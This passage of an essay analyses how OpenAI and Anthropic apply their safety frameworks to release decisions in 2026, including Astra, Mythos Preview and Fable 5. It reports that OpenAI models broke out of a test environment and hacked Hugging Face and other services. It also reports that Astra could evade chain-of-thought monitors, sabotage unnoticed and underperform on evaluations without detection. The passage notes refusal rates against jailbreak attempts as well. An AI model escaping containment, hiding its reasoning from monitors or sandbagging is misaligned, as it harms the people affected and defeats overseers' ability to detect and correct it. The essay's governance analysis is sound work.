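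Whether a model can do these things is mostly a question of fact, so two committees with the same test results should usually agree. They could still disagree about the wording. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company's model Astra took over a computer through a protected web browser and gained full control of a protected operating system. A sceptic could ask whether these two count as "many" critical systems. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written for regulators, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Sharing this default should improve agreement, because committees that are unsure would lean the same way.

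Other thresholds are harder to define precisely. One Anthropic threshold covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before, and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. If capability previously grew ninefold in a year by some measure, it would now have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

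Suppose instead that other sources of progress decline, so that progress without AI would fall from ten points a year to five, but AI tools bring it back to ten. AI has then doubled the rate from what it would have been, but the overall rate has not changed. Anthropic amended the policy in July 2026 to clarify that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. Before the amendment, two reviewers could have agreed on every figure but disagreed about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

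Thresholds give even less guidance on whether to release a dangerous model once it has safeguards. OpenAI requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. Neither company publishes how much benefit would justify a given level of risk.

Suppose that releasing a model would help defenders prevent 100 serious computer break-ins, but would also create a 1 per cent chance of an attack as damaging as 6,000 of them. The expected harm is

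0.01 × 6,000 = 60

An executive who weighs expected harm and benefit equally would release the model, since the expected harm of 60 is less than the expected benefit of 100. Another who counts catastrophic harm double, because society may not recover from it, would put the harm at 120 and refuse. They agree about the model's abilities, the probability of catastrophe and the damage it would cause. More testing would not settle their disagreement unless it changed these estimates enough for both to make the same decision.

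OpenAI's framework has the same problem, although its test mentions only risk. Benefits enter indirectly, because OpenAI instructs its Safety Advisory Group to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The group therefore has to consider how a safeguard would burden users and the company, but the framework doesn't define how much disruption is too much.

### OpenAI slows down and then releases Astra

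OpenAI released Astra, the first model it rated Critical, after a serious failure involving other models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks |
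| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

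OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives both the break-in and preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. It said Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, although Forlini reported the rating that day as settled. In September OpenAI said the two-week pause came after the break-in. The pause was therefore not an automatic result of the Critical rating, and an outsider can't tell what the company would have done about the rating alone.

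Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, once a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework sets out security controls only for the lower "High" level. OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

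Some work on Astra continued in the meantime. OpenAI said in its 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing only the activities that did not yet meet the stronger controls. A strict reader would call that a breach of the instruction to halt. OpenAI could answer that it had not confirmed the rating, and that by imposing new controls it was specifying the missing standard as it went. Outsiders can't decide between the two readings because there is no published Critical standard to compare with those controls.

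OpenAI reported that the slowdown delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also adopted a clear rule for serious alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Whoever wants to continue has to prove that it is safe, and two shifts of staff should usually make the same decision. The release decision also requires a positive finding that the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI has not said how sure it must be.

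### The reasons for releasing Astra

OpenAI published a good deal of evidence in favor of release. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also built tests around the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did.

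These figures show that Astra is safer than Sol in those tests, but not that it is safe enough. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get past its refusals at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards for requests that get through, including software that looks for misuse. It is still impossible to tell from the refusal rate alone whether the company should have waited for 95 per cent or could have released the model at 85.

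OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also contains the best argument against release. OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, their written reasoning, for signs of bad behaviour. Astra is better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. It could also deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection. This weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI relies on and casts some doubt on the test results.

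OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which someone told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This drop makes the release easier to justify if Astra behaves better, but it is a warning if Astra hides bad behaviour better. OpenAI's tests of actions, such as the attacks on surrounding systems, support the explanation that Astra behaves better, though a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. Critics can make this objection in specific terms because OpenAI published the unfavourable result alongside the favourable ones.

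OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also sometimes slow or stop harmless work, including work to protect computers. It gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first and planned to include more defenders later. A hospital's security team outside that group would have to wait, while attackers might find similar help elsewhere. OpenAI accepted that delay to reduce the risk of misuse, but didn't estimate how many attacks would be prevented by delaying wider access or by granting it immediately.

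In its four statements on Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI wrote throughout that "we" had concluded or decided, and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to the CEO or the CEO's designee, so outsiders know who was responsible. But they can't learn from the statements what the group recommended, whether the leadership followed its advice, or whether the board's committee looked at the decision. The framework lets employees ask for a summary of the group's recommendation but does not give the public that right.

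The people preparing the evidence may also have changed during the review. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its work to other groups, and mentions concern that this would dilute oversight. The advice depends on who runs the tests, and they can change while the formal chain from advisers to CEO to board stays the same.

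Astra makes the next decision somewhat easier to predict. If another model reaches Critical for hacking, OpenAI will probably add monitoring, limit the most dangerous abilities to chosen users and release the rest. The case is less helpful for predicting how long that will take, or which test result would lead OpenAI to refuse to release a model.

A release decision also comes too late for some risks. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, before the public could use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers containment during research, alignment tests for internal use, and protections at release. A committee that reviews only finished products would miss the first two stages.

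### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their software. In June it released to everyone Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Restricting Mythos Preview kept it away from most attackers, but also from most defenders. A large company on the list could use it to look for flaws in its software before criminals found them, while a small one with the same flaws could not. The release of Fable 5 spread the benefit more widely, but with more risk that someone would get round the safeguards. It also meant that people with harmless questions about security might get a worse answer.

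The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer authority over both decisions, and its changelog records no change to that arrangement between February and July 2026. These documents don't show who else influenced the decisions. If Anthropic's case for either decision had relied heavily on what rivals were doing, the board and the Trust would have had to approve the Risk Report.

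An outsider could not have used the policy's thresholds to predict the restriction, because they cover chemical and biological weapons, AI that might sabotage the organisations relying on it, and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic does reserve the right to hold back a model in circumstances the policy doesn't list. OpenAI's framework has a cybersecurity threshold, so its users could at least have foreseen that a model like Astra would need extra safeguards.

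Anthropic made different release decisions about similar models in April and June. The obvious difference is the new safeguards, and the decisions would be consistent if Anthropic's rule is to release a model with this level of hacking ability once it can divert the dangerous requests. To apply that rule to a third model, an outsider would also need to know how many dangerous requests the safeguards are allowed to let through and how many harmless ones they are allowed to divert.

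Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with similar designs, giving selected users the full hacking abilities and everyone else a guarded version. They agreed less about pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI disclosed its slowdown, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios considered this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public. But the companies were judging different models after different incidents, so the contrast can't show that either would have decided the other's case differently.

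### When the rules depend on rivals

Both companies have rewritten their frameworks since the start of 2025, much as Google replaced its AI principles. Some of the most important changes let a company take its competitors' behaviour into account.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The company reasons that its precautions achieve less when a similar model is available without them.

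Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts disagreed about the new policy, with some praising OpenAI for voluntarily publishing an updated framework. The article contrasted the new treatment of "critical risk" models with the company's earlier position that it would release nothing above "medium risk". The article describes the direction of the change fairly, although the policy's conditions are stricter than a general permission to match competitors.

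The same revision removed persuasion from the abilities that OpenAI tracks under the framework. The company argued that political manipulation does not fit its definition of severe harm and needs remedies beyond one company's tests, such as usage rules and state laws. OpenAI later included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California and European requirements. That document also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A risk of 500 deaths would meet the second framework's definition but not the first's, so a reviewer needs to know which document applies before deciding whether the company followed its rules.

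Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

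The argument has a weakness when every company uses it. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and attackers need only one of them. If four companies have already released theirs, the fifth adds almost no risk by releasing its own. Each company can reason this way about the other four and conclude that its own release hardly matters. Yet if all five withheld their models, the attackers would have none to use.

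Anthropic's policy has some protections against this. If the company relies on the argument, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must also approve. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Such a warning would be unusually candid, but someone worried about the model might reasonably find it strange coming from the company releasing it.

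The policy also makes decisions depend on whether Anthropic leads its competitors. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Without that lead, the promise no longer applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. The policy would therefore allow Anthropic to delay a model in March and release it with the same safeguards in June because a rival had caught up. This treats like cases alike only if a rival's progress is a good reason to expose the public to the risk.

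Smaller amendments can also change a verdict. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that a few employees stealing the model would not change that risk much. This reasoning is plausible and public, but a security system that failed the old standard because of insiders could pass the new one without any improvement. Anthropic publishes a changelog, so readers can at least check which standard applied on a given date.

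### The Trust, outside reviewers and Claude's constitution

Yoshino and Lemos, the Oversight Board members who want AI companies to accept independent oversight, have criticised the Long-Term Benefit Trust as opaque. The policy now gives the Trust a larger role. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. But the policy does not require the Trust to publish its reasons or votes, and a review it requests may be private, so the public might never know if the trustees objected to a release.

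Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full Risk Report may describe how to defeat the company's safeguards. The Trust could still announce whether it had approved or rejected a report and give the main reason without disclosing technical details. Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance could see the unredacted reports. The policy now guarantees that at least 200 employees can see them, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

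Outside reviewers could make up for part of this. They publish their own assessment, including any disagreement with Anthropic's reasoning, and they are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic must use them if the Trust asks for a review, or if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. However, reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within another 30 days. The executives have usually decided by then, so the review can embarrass them but may come too late to affect the release. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

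OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This resembles what the AI Evaluator Forum had asked leading companies to do. OpenAI could also give two of the four the same question and publish both answers, which would be the first direct evidence of whether independent reviewers agree about one of its models.

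Yoshino and Lemos also endorsed the complaint that nothing enforces Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public account of the values and behaviour it wants from its models. The constitution is a standard for how Claude should act, so it can't settle whether Anthropic should release a model. Readers can compare Claude's answers with the constitution, much as readers of an Oversight Board decision can compare a post with Meta's rules. But where helping one person might harm another, two readers could accept the constitution and still disagree about Claude's answer.

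The Responsible Scaling Policy contains one plan for checking whether Claude's training follows the constitution. Anthropic intends to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for problems, including training data or methods that conflict with the constitution. This could catch an employee who secretly trained Claude to favor someone's interests. However, Anthropic would be checking its own training, and under the policy a user who thinks Claude has broken the constitution cannot appeal to anyone outside the company.
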